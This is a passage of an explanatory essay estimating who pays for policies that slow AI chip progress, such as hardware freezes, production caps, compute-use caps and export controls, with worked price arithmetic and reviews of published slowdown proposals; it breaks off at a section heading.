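# Who Bears the Costs of Deliberately Slowing AI Hardware Progress

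## How a limit on chips becomes a cost for someone

Training and running AI models takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and AI chips, which are processors designed mainly for this job, do nearly all of it. The computing power these chips supply has been more than doubling every year. Some people who think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe want governments to slow that growth by limiting chip research, production, purchases or use. Opponents object that a measure aimed at a handful of AI companies would raise costs for many others, including phone and car makers, scientists, small firms and poorer countries.

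Whether the objection holds depends on who ends up paying for a measure, which economists call its incidence. This can be someone other than the party the law names. A government can order chip makers to produce less and leave them richer, because each chip they still sell fetches a higher price. It can also restrict only the largest AI developers and make computing cheaper for everyone else, at least for a while. Both results follow from fairly simple arithmetic, which requires some facts about chips.

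### Who handles an AI chip

A few companies design AI chips, most famously Nvidia, but also Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, describes how the chips are made. Most designers send their blueprints to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which fabricates nearly the entire world supply. TSMC joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Chip factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. US export controls, which forbid selling a product abroad without a government licence, cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Huawei accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

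The five designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. About half were Nvidia's, and Nvidia supplied over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Its revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI.

The buyers are a small group too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. (Compute is the amount of calculation available or used.) These companies keep some of it for their own products and rent out much of the rest. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers, although others use most of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The developers then sell access to their models, usually at a price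 per token, which is a short piece of text. Other firms build products on those models and sell them to the public.

A more expensive chip can change several other prices before a chatbot user notices anything. At each step, the seller decides how much of the increase to pass on. Economists call that share the pass-through.

### Units for computing power

Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

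Because AI chips differ greatly in speed, analysts count them in units of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts every other chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second (operations on numbers stored in eight binary digits) by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates have a 90% interval that spans roughly a factor of two, because chip companies do not consistently disclose what they sell.

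A regulator needs a performance threshold, the technical score above which a chip or cluster falls under a rule. One candidate score is Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second, so the score stays about the same whichever format the maker advertises. Several governments have also set thresholds for models, with duties that begin once a training run passes a given number of FLOP.

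All of these measures come from specification sheets. Real speed depends on memory, software and the connections between chips, so two chips with the same score can do quite different amounts of useful work. A buyer whose work gains little from a high score can still fall under a rule meant for AI developers.

### What a policy could slow, and how fast it is growing now

A government that wants to slow AI computing can target hardware progress, the yearly improvement in computing per dollar and per watt. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which makes a unit of computing about a third cheaper every year. Progress has been slower over the longer run, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a price fall of about 24% a year. It is also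 uneven. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market.

A government could leave chip designers alone and limit how many chips factories make. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been about 2.5 times that of a year earlier since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. That growth comes from both better chips and higher spending. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, a rise of 56%. Combined with the 49% improvement in chips, that implies roughly 2.3 times the computing power, close to the measured 2.5. If hardware progress had stopped completely, sales of computing power would still have grown by more than half each year, provided buyers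 kept raising their budgets.

Or a government could regulate use, which has grown faster than compute capacity or the compute in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a long task, rose 4.6-fold. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models, rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to a series reconstructed from archived web pages in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026).

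AI use can grow faster than the supply of chips because developers keep getting more out of each chip. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Zhang and colleagues find a slower fall of about 70% a year in what buyers on OpenRouter pay for a given quality. Even that is much faster than the fall of a third a year that hardware explains. Better models and software must account for most of the rest, and a limit on chips would not directly restrict them.

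### A freeze on hardware progress

Suppose the price of a unit of computing falls 30% a year, a little less than the recent rate. After three years it would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343 of its starting level. If a government freezes hardware progress for those three years, the price stays at its starting level. At the end of the freeze, buyers pay 1/0.343, or about 2.9, times what they would have paid.

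A milder policy might halve the rate of price decline, from 30% a year to 15%. After three years, the price would be 0.85 cubed, or 0.614, of its starting level instead of 0.343, so buyers would pay about 1.8 times what they would have paid without the policy. The extra cost would be about 41% of what it would be if the policy stopped the decline entirely.

The result depends on the assumed rate of progress. At Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year, a three-year freeze leaves the price 3.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been, with a range of 2.5 to 4.6 across the confidence interval. The slower long-run trend gives 2.3. Timing also matters because progress comes in jumps. A freeze during the flat stretch of 2023 and early 2024 would have cost buyers very little, while one just before Blackwell would have cost them a lot.

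Buyers in this example lose a price cut they would otherwise have received. Because no price goes up, the loss is easy to overlook and hard to measure afterwards. A laboratory that needs a fixed amount of computing pays 2.9 times as much as it otherwise would, and one with a fixed budget gets 34% of the computing it would have had. If progress resumes at the old pace after the freeze, buyers stay three years behind permanently. They catch up only if designers kept working during the freeze and can release several years of improvement at once, which is more likely under a ban on selling better chips than under a ban on researching them.

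Most of the extra spending under a freeze pays for real resources rather than adding to anyone's profit, because an old design uses more silicon and electricity for the same calculation. The large exception is rent on chips that are already running. A freeze stops the yearly fall in their value, so their owners can keep charging rents that new generations would have undercut. Renters bear that cost, and the main gainers are the five companies with 71% of AI compute.

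For end users, the freeze removes only one of several forces that lower the price of AI services. The quality-adjusted price of those services falls 70% a year, which makes a given service about 37 times cheaper over three years. Without the hardware contribution, a factor of 2.9, it would still become nearly 13 times cheaper. This assumes that software would keep improving at the same speed on frozen hardware, which is doubtful because developers need computing power to find the improvements.

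### A cap on quantity

A cap on the number of chips raises their price by limiting supply. Suppose buyers purchase 100 units of computing at a price of 1, which is also what each unit costs to make. If the government then allows only 70 units, buyers bid up the price until they want only 70.

How far a limit raises the price depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises 1%. If a limit cuts sales from 100 units at a price of 1 to 70 units, and the elasticity is 1, buyers still spend 100 in total, so the price rises to 100/70 = 1.43. Buyers pay 0.43 more for each of the 70 units, or 30 in all. They also lose 5.7 on the 30 units they no longer buy, which were worth between 1 and 1.43 each to them but used to cost 1. Their total loss is 35.7, the area to the left of the demand curve between the two prices, which here is 100 times the natural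 logarithm of 100/70.

The 30 is a scarcity rent, extra income for whoever holds the restricted good or the permit to make it. Chip makers collect it if the government gives the permits away, and the treasury collects it if the government auctions them. The 5.7 is a deadweight loss, which nobody receives, and it is the only part that makes society as a whole poorer in this example.

If the elasticity is 2, buyers can more easily go without computing, so the price rises only to 1.20. They lose 16.3, of which 13.7 is a transfer. If the elasticity is 0.5, buyers can hardly do without computing, and the cap hurts them much more.

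| Elasticity of demand | Price after the cap | Buyers lose | Transferred to permit holders or sellers | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.04 | 85.7 | 72.9 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 35.7 | 30.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.7 |

*Cap at 70 units, 100 units sold before the cap, unit cost of 1. Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.*

In every row, more than four fifths of what buyers lose becomes someone else's income. The cost to society is therefore 5.7, not the 35.7 an opponent of the policy might cite. But a supporter who cites only the 5.7 leaves out most of the buyers' loss, and buyers have no guarantee of getting any of the rent back.

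A fixed cap costs buyers more each year if demand keeps growing. Suppose that a year later buyers would want 160 units at the old price, roughly in line with the recent growth in spending on AI chips, and the cap stays at 70. With an elasticity of 1, the price rises to 2.29. Buyers lose 132, of which 90 is rent and 42 is deadweight loss, which goes to nobody. The rent has tripled and the deadweight loss has grown more than sevenfold, because the cap now shuts out uses that are worth much more than they cost.

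Some of the rent can also go to chip owners who hold no permits, because chips last for years. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the 100 units are next year's planned stock and growth continues at that pace, about 33 are already installed, and a cap of 70 on the total leaves room for 37 new ones. Owners of the installed units can charge the higher price as soon as it appears, so they collect about 14 of the 30 units of rent.

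A ceiling on chip use can lower prices for the buyers it doesn't restrict. Suppose large AI developers use 30 of 100 units for training runs that a new rule forbids. Chip owners then have to find other customers for those units. If the remaining buyers have an elasticity of demand of 1, the price must fall from 1 to 0.70 before they take up all 100 units. Those buyers gain about 25, chip owners lose 30, and the developers lose whatever the forbidden runs were worth to them beyond the 30 they paid. The low price is temporary, because makers whose chips sell below cost will make fewer of them. Until supply falls, a university that rents computing is better off under the rule.

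### How strongly buyers react to price

The elasticity is the most important number in the calculation. In the table, the loss to buyers from the same 30% cut differs more than fivefold between elasticities of 0.5 and 2.

There are few published estimates of how much demand for computing responds to price. In *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, Hull and Sattath (2026) needed this elasticity for matrix multiplication, the operation that dominates AI computing, but knew of no study that had measured it. The closest estimates they found were for rented cloud machines in general. These were 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, between 0.63 and 0.94 in one recent study, and about 0.5 in another. The first figure comes from *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, which found that demand was extremely inelastic for buying and renting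 servers and modestly elastic only in the public cloud.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate how demand for AI tokens responds to price. On OpenRouter, several companies host the same openly available model at different prices, so researchers can hold quality fixed and measure how use changes when one host changes its price. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimate an elasticity of 1.11. This figure overstates how much total use would fall if every host raised its price, because most customers who leave an expensive host presumably switch to a cheaper one selling the identical model. OpenRouter's software also steers traffic towards cheaper hosts, which may account for some of the measured response. Demirer and colleagues conclude that market-wide demand is less elastic than 1.11 in the short run, and they leave the long run open.

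Demand could well respond more to price in the long run. OpenRouter's traffic grew nearly 14,000-fold while the quality-adjusted price fell by a factor of about 25, which implies an elasticity near 3. That is much too high to take at face value, because the marketplace was small in early 2024 and most of its growth came from new customers and new kinds of program, many of which would have turned up at a constant price. Still, firms need time to rebuild their products around a cheaper input, and presumably also to reduce their reliance on one that has become more expensive.

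For a sudden cap, the best guess seems to be an elasticity between 0.5 and 1, which puts buyers' losses in the upper two rows of the table. A cap announced years ahead probably does less damage per unit of computing removed. Both guesses are based on markets for cloud machines and tokens, and demand for chips may be different.

### When sellers have market power

The examples so far assume that a unit costs the same to make however many the factories produce, and that sellers compete until the price equals that cost. Hull and Sattath make the same assumptions in a model of subsidised computing, in which competition passes the whole subsidy on to buyers as a lower price. Buyers would also bear the whole of a cost increase. The AI chip market fits neither assumption well.

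Nvidia's margins are high. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e chip delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. Part of that gap is Nvidia's margin, but the comparison favors Google, which pays its manufacturing partners for chips it designed itself and has no outside price to report.

In the earlier example of a cap at 70 with an elasticity of 1, suppose each unit costs only 0.5 to make and sells for 1 before the cap. Buyers still lose 35.7, since their loss depends only on the price. If sellers receive the permits free, they collect 30 more on the units they still sell but lose a profit of 0.5 on each of the 30 units they no longer make, for a net gain of 15. The loss to society is 35.7 less 15, or 20.7, nearly four times the figure for competitive sellers. High margins make a cap more wasteful because each unit no longer made was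 worth much more to buyers than it cost to make. Sellers still gain because the cap stops them from undercutting one another.

Market power also affects how much of a cost increase, such as a tax on chips or a costly licensing procedure, sellers pass on to buyers. A single seller facing demand with a constant elasticity of 2 charges twice its unit cost, so a $1 increase in that cost raises its price by $2. If the demand curve is a straight line instead, the seller raises its price by only $0.50 and absorbs the rest. Assuming that sellers pass on exactly the full increase can therefore understate or overstate the rise in price, depending on the shape of the demand curve, which is harder to measure than the elasticity.

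A policy's cost is only what it adds to the effects of any existing shortage. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, and memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. If factories could supply only 80 units, a cap at 90 would cost nobody anything. A cap at 70 would cost buyers 13.4 instead of 35.7, because the shortage would already have pushed the price to 1.25. Chip makers and memory makers would have been collecting a scarcity rent before any government acted. The added cost could be nil in a year of tight supply and large once new factories open.

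Cloud prices in China suggest how a shortage of chips can raise costs for customers. Alibaba and Tencent raised their cloud prices in early 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba, Tencent Hike Cloud Prices as AI Boom Drives Up Hardware Costs* (2026). Raymond Zhan, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said prices rose most for advanced AI computing and high-end storage, which he attributed to the limited supply of powerful chips. Standard cloud products also became more expensive, so some customers with no interest in AI paid more too. Alibaba also cited a surge in use, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from passing on higher hardware costs and how much from ordinary demand.

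At the next step, chips and computing time make up only 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies with published breakdowns, according to Epoch AI. If the cap at 70 raised the price of computing by 43% and a developer kept using the same amount, its total costs would rise by 23% to 27%. The developer could recover that by charging more per token, or it could keep the price and serve a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would lead to both even without a cap. Those willing to pay would face higher prices for the most capable models, while everyday users would move to cheaper, smaller ones. It also predicts that those smaller models will quickly catch up with today's best, in which case everyday users would keep what they already have but miss some of the improvement they would otherwise have gotten.

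## Identify what the proposal restricts

An estimate of who pays has to start from what a proposal restricts, because a freeze on hardware progress, a cap on the number of chips and a ceiling on their use affect prices differently. Published proposals rarely fit one of these types exactly. Some combine several restrictions, and some of the best-known calls to slow AI down do not restrict chips.

### Limits on chip research and chip factories

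The idea of deliberately slowing hardware progress is older than the current AI boom. In 2012 the pseudonymous writer Gwern published the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, whose title refers to the decades-long trend of processors becoming cheaper and more powerful. Gwern's subject was brain emulation, software that would reproduce the workings of a human brain. Emulation would take enormous computing power, while AI built from scratch might need much less if researchers found efficient algorithms, so slower hardware progress would tend to delay emulation more than AI. A government that followed the essay would be trying to get AI first, which is nearly the opposite of what supporters of a slowdown want today.

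Gwern considers restricting either chip research or chip factories. If governments ended research, factories could still cut costs somewhat with existing methods, but prices would soon level off. If governments shut the factories and let research continue, engineers would know how to make better chips but could make them only in small, expensive batches. Factories look like the easier target. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and a new plant cost billions of dollars and was hard to hide because of its size and its demand for power and water. Gwern sets no performance threshold or end date. He asks whether such a policy could work and does not try to prove that it would be a good idea.

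Gwern thinks a limit of this kind would probably act as a price floor on processing power. According to the essay, it would likely hurt users of embedded processors (the small chips inside appliances and machinery), people in poorer countries and businesses that had planned on cheaper chips. Gwern doesn't estimate how much each group would lose, but describes several accidents that cut the supply of computer parts about as abruptly as a regulator could.

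In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck a hub that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Backblaze, an online backup company, had been paying $0.04 per gigabyte just before the floods. Its cost rose as high as $0.06 and didn't return to $0.04 until September 2013. Gwern concludes that the floods set the industry back two years and that it never caught up. Gwern assumed that drive prices halve every year, so a two-year delay would leave buyers paying four times what they otherwise would have. But Backblaze's costs had fallen only 45% over the two years to January 2011, and at that rate buyers would pay about 1.8 times as much. Mergers also reduced the industry to three manufacturers around the same time, so the floods probably don't explain all of the slow progress that followed.

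A limit on AI chip production would plausibly affect companies without long-term contracts first, as a memory shortage in 1993 suggests. That July, an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan wiped out most of the world's supply of a resin used to package memory chips. One dealer reported that the average spot price of memory rose from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks. An analyst expected IBM and Apple, which bought memory under long-term contracts, to pay only about $30 more per computer, but expected the hundreds of smaller computer makers that bought on the spot market to add $100 to $150. The analyst made these forecasts during a panic.

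The most detailed proposal to restrict chip research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the 10^24 FLOP limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, a much cheaper Chinese model, took about four times the limit.

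To enforce this, the treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster to keep them in a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in two years, so a developer who stayed below the threshold would need years to finish a forbidden training run.

The treaty's limits on research affect hardware more directly. *Article VIII*, in a version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists the kinds of research that governments would restrict, including advances in the fabrication of AI chips or their components, the design of faster or more efficient AI chips, and better methods for training models. An international body would class each activity as either Controlled (allowed under monitoring) or Banned.

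The cost to buyers depends heavily on that choice. If the body banned all improvements in chip design for ten years, and the price of computing would otherwise have fallen 30% a year, buyers would end up paying about 35 times what they would have paid without the ban. At the slower long-run trend of 24% a year, they would pay about 16 times as much. Neither number is a forecast, because nobody knows whether either trend would last ten years. But Scher and colleagues say the agreement might have to last for decades, and the gap grows every year. If the body instead classed most chip research as Controlled, prices might keep falling almost as fast as before.

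Scher and colleagues would restrict research, though they admit this is normally a bad idea, because algorithms keep improving. Each year, better algorithms cut the operations needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third. Developers could therefore train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed FLOP threshold. To prevent this, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold until they were monitoring ordinary home computers.

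Hardware progress creates a similar problem for the cluster rule. If computing kept getting 30% cheaper each year, 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $14,000 by 2035. A rule meant for companies would then cover many hobbyists and small laboratories. A ban on better chips keeps the rule narrow, but everyone who buys computing pays higher prices as a result.

The treaty would let factories make any number of AI chips and sell them to buyers in member countries, because the drafters want people to go on using today's AI. Countries that refused to join could buy neither the chips nor the equipment for making them. Developers of the largest models would be affected first, because they would lose their next training runs. Chip designers and equipment makers would then lose sales, since customers replace old chips mainly to get better ones. The treaty's regular budget would come from the members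 of its governing council, initially the United States and China, so their taxpayers would pay for much of the inspection. The drafters acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would give up useful AI capabilities.

The conditions for lifting the restrictions are loosely defined. They include years of success in research on making AI do what its developers intend, and wide agreement that the methods would work on far more capable systems. A buyer planning around the treaty would have little idea whether it would end in five years or thirty.

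### Removing the chips

In April 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger called for governments to dismantle the compute supply chain. They would get rid of the AI chips already in data centres and shut down the factories that build advanced chips, most importantly TSMC's. Krueger sets no exact performance threshold. Governments would start with the most advanced technology and might have to reach further back, which gets harder with each older generation. The restrictions have no planned end, and Krueger wants programs to stop anyone from rebuilding the industry, possibly including surveillance of people who used to work in it.

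The argument for such a drastic step is that it might require less surveillance overall. If dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build every year, governments may end up monitoring almost everyone unless they remove the chips. With the chips gone, they would need to watch only a few factories and a fairly small number of experts.

Krueger suggests that governments buy out the companies and pay owners who hand in chips, perhaps well above the market price for chips that nobody has accounted for. Taxpayers would then pay first. At the late-2025 sales rate, buying back one year's AI chips at their original price would cost about $240 billion, before any compensation for factories or lost profits. Without compensation, the cost would fall first on chip makers and the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

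Krueger thinks consumers would lose little besides AI, since phones and laptops haven't improved much recently. That may be right if the proposal restricts only AI chips, but it is less clear if it restricts factories, because TSMC also uses some of its advanced processes to make smartphone processors.

### Plan A and its production cap

*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues, tells a story about how the world could avoid disaster if governments adopted its proposal, a set of policies called Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published it in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

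Under the deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would begin by ordering chip companies to sell only to licensed customers and moving existing chips into licensed data centres. Each country could send auditors to the other's sites. The forecasters think governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and most of the rest can be traced through sales records. Both countries' new AI models would be subject to the same capability limit, which would rise over time.

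Another Astral Codex Ten post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, describes the burden on industry. Chip factories and buyers would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The blog's writer, who contributed to Plan A, guesses that this would raise chip prices by "a few percent" but offers no calculation. If prices fall 30% a year, a 3% increase would cancel about one month of hardware progress. However, the guess covers only the paperwork and security, and Plan A also limits the quantity of chips.

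The cap on quantity is loose. In the scenario, governments limit growth in the production of computing power and robots to fourfold a year. Sales of computing power have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap at that level would restrict nobody today. The American limit for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, more than 300 times what the whole world had bought by late 2025.

Compute growth under Plan A slows down later. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research group Forethought, puts the increase in total compute at about 100-fold by 2033 and a further 100-fold by 2040. The second increase is slightly less than a doubling each year, which is slower than today's growth. Forethought objects that so much hardware would make AI development dangerously fast if the deal ever collapsed.

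The cap is generous, but it still raises prices in the story because AI and robots do a large share of all work by the early 2030s, and buyers want far more of both than the cap allows. Producers need a permit for each robot, and the price of a permit reaches about $200,000. Permits for compute would work the same way. The expected cost of this part of Plan A therefore depends on a forecast of demand. If AI turns out to be less useful than the forecasters expect, demand never reaches the cap, and the cap costs buyers nothing.

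Permit buyers would pay first and presumably pass on part of the cost. The permit price is a scarcity rent, and Plan A's supporters want it to go to the public. According to the blog post *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments would auction the permits and use the proceeds for a citizens' dividend. Astral Codex Ten reports that the dividend would track compute production and rise from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Those amounts assume unprecedented economic growth. The auction is an ordinary idea, and it is the main difference between this cap and one that gives the rent to Nvidia.

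Phones and laptops would stay outside the cap unless their combined computing power grew to about twice today's level.

### The calls to "pace" AI

By late 2026, people who wanted to slow AI usually spoke of "pacing" it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes a pause, which stops development, from pacing, which means choosing the speed of development and changing it as society becomes more or less able to cope. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean as a policy. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of ability are developed. Neither description mentions chips.

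The best-known statements don't either. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

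Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training runs, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

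These measures restrict AI models and training, not the number or performance of chips made, and AI companies would bear the costs first. A company that has to wait 90 days still owns or rents its chips during the wait, so it has a strong incentive to use them for something else.

The AI Futures Project has turned this idea into a specific rule. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies log what each chip is doing and publish the totals for independent auditors to check. Companies would then have to move compute away from capabilities research (research that makes models more capable). In a companion piece, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research needs such disclosures, because otherwise a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored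 chips.

Larsen and Dean use an invented company to illustrate how the rule would shift compute. The share spent on capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Other research, which includes safety, rises from 4% to 11%. No company has published figures like these, so the real split may be quite different. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by about a year.

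The proposal defines capabilities work broadly, as anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Some safety researchers would therefore be competing for the capped share. Because the cap is a percentage, a company can use one more unit of computing for capabilities research if it uses nearly six more units for other things. It might therefore buy more chips and sell more AI services in order to do more research, which would benefit customers but weaken the slowdown.

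The proposal doesn't restrict chip production, but it may be only the first stage. Larsen and Dean don't think a one-year delay would be enough, and they want governments to use the year to adopt something like Plan A or MIRI's treaty. An AI customer could gain from the use cap for a year and then face a limit on chips.

### Who pays first, and what happens to prices

| Measure | First payer | Likely effect on the price of computing |
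|---|---|---|
| Ban on better chips or factories (Gwern, MIRI treaty) | Chip designers and equipment makers | Stops falling, so the cost to buyers grows every year |
| Removal of AI chips and factories (Krueger) | Taxpayers if owners receive compensation, otherwise chip owners and makers | Very large rise, if AI computing remains on sale at all |
| Registration and inspection (Plan A) | Chip factories, large buyers and data centres | Rise of a few percent, by one supporter's guess |
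| Production cap with auctioned permits (Plan A) | Buyers of permits | None until the cap binds, then a rise |
| Ban on large training runs (MIRI treaty) | Developers of the largest models | Fall at first, though the treaty's chip research ban pushes the other way |
| Cap on capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | AI developers | Fall at first, then a return towards cost |
| Testing and waiting periods (Amodei) | AI developers | Small, possibly a temporary fall |

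A production cap leaves everyone bidding for fewer chips, while a use cap removes one group of bidders. Suppose the AI industry uses 100 units of computing, 60 for capabilities research and 40 for customers. With a unit cost of 1 and an elasticity of 1 for both groups, as in the earlier example, a production cap of 70 units raises the price to 1.43, and customers get 28 units instead of 40.

Now suppose the government leaves production alone and limits capabilities research to a fifth of all computing. Researchers get 20 units, which leaves 80 for customers who had been buying 40. The price has to fall to 0.50 for customers to buy them all. If the government imposes both rules, researchers get 14 of the 70 units and customers get 56, at a price of 0.71. Customers then pay less per unit than they did before either rule, even though the country has fewer chips.

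These low prices last only until chip makers cut production and the price returns to 1. Customers then buy 40 units again and researchers are allowed 10, so the industry is half its former size and the production cap of 70 no longer matters. Chip makers bear much of the long-run cost of the use cap, even though the rule doesn't mention them.

Growth in demand could shorten this adjustment. If demand at the old price doubled within a year, customers would buy all 80 units and the price would return to 1 without any cut in production. AI use has been growing quickly, so a dip of about a year seems more likely than a long slump in chip sales.

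Customers might also see less of the price cut than the example suggests. An AI company that can't use its chips for research doesn't have to cut prices until customers use them all. If the short-run price elasticity of demand is below 1, as seems likely, an industry-wide price cut would reduce revenue, so a company with few rivals would rather cancel chip orders or give up rented capacity. It could also raise usage limits or offer larger models at the same price, which would still benefit customers. Competition between AI companies would push them to pass on the benefit, as would a rule that set a minimum share of compute for customers.

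Customers still lose something under a use cap, because the next generation of models arrives later. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this loss with the loss from taking compute for safety research directly from customers. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking compute from customers gives them less service now but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capabilities research doesn't affect customers at first, but it delays the benefits they would get from better models.

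Which source is better for customers depends on how much they stand to gain from the finished models. Gan finds that if the gain is large enough, they lose less by giving up some service now than by waiting. A customer who mainly wants cheap access to current AI would therefore benefit from Larsen and Dean's rule, while one who is waiting for a much better model might prefer to pay more today.

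## Check the estimate against chip export controls on China

The calculations so far use invented quantities. The closest thing to a real test is the US rules that have restricted AI chip sales to China since October 2022. The comparison is loose because Washington wanted to keep the best chips out of one country, not to shrink the world's supply, and Beijing later blocked some of the chips that Washington allowed. But the rules did make AI chips scarce for a large group of buyers, and four years of prices and company accounts show who bore the costs.

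### Four years of rules and reversals

The October 2022 rule covered chips with a Total Processing Performance of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the US government dropped the connection-speed condition, which brought those two under the rule. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed below the new thresholds. It has about 15% of the H100's processing score but faster memory, so it is weak at training models and fairly good at running them.

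In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too. That summer it agreed to allow the sales if Nvidia paid the government 15% of its revenue from them. Trump confirmed the deal in August, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to a summary of the *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

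The much stronger H200 had a similar history. Trump said in 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and from January 2026 US officials reviewed applications one by one. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and the US charged a 25% tariff on them. Chinese customs then stopped them at the border. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as still negligible in July, although more buyers had licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August.

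Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Three weeks later it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. If computing keeps getting a third cheaper every year, their owners lose about a third of the chips' value each year they stay there. The same month, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries' data centres.

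### What American suppliers lost

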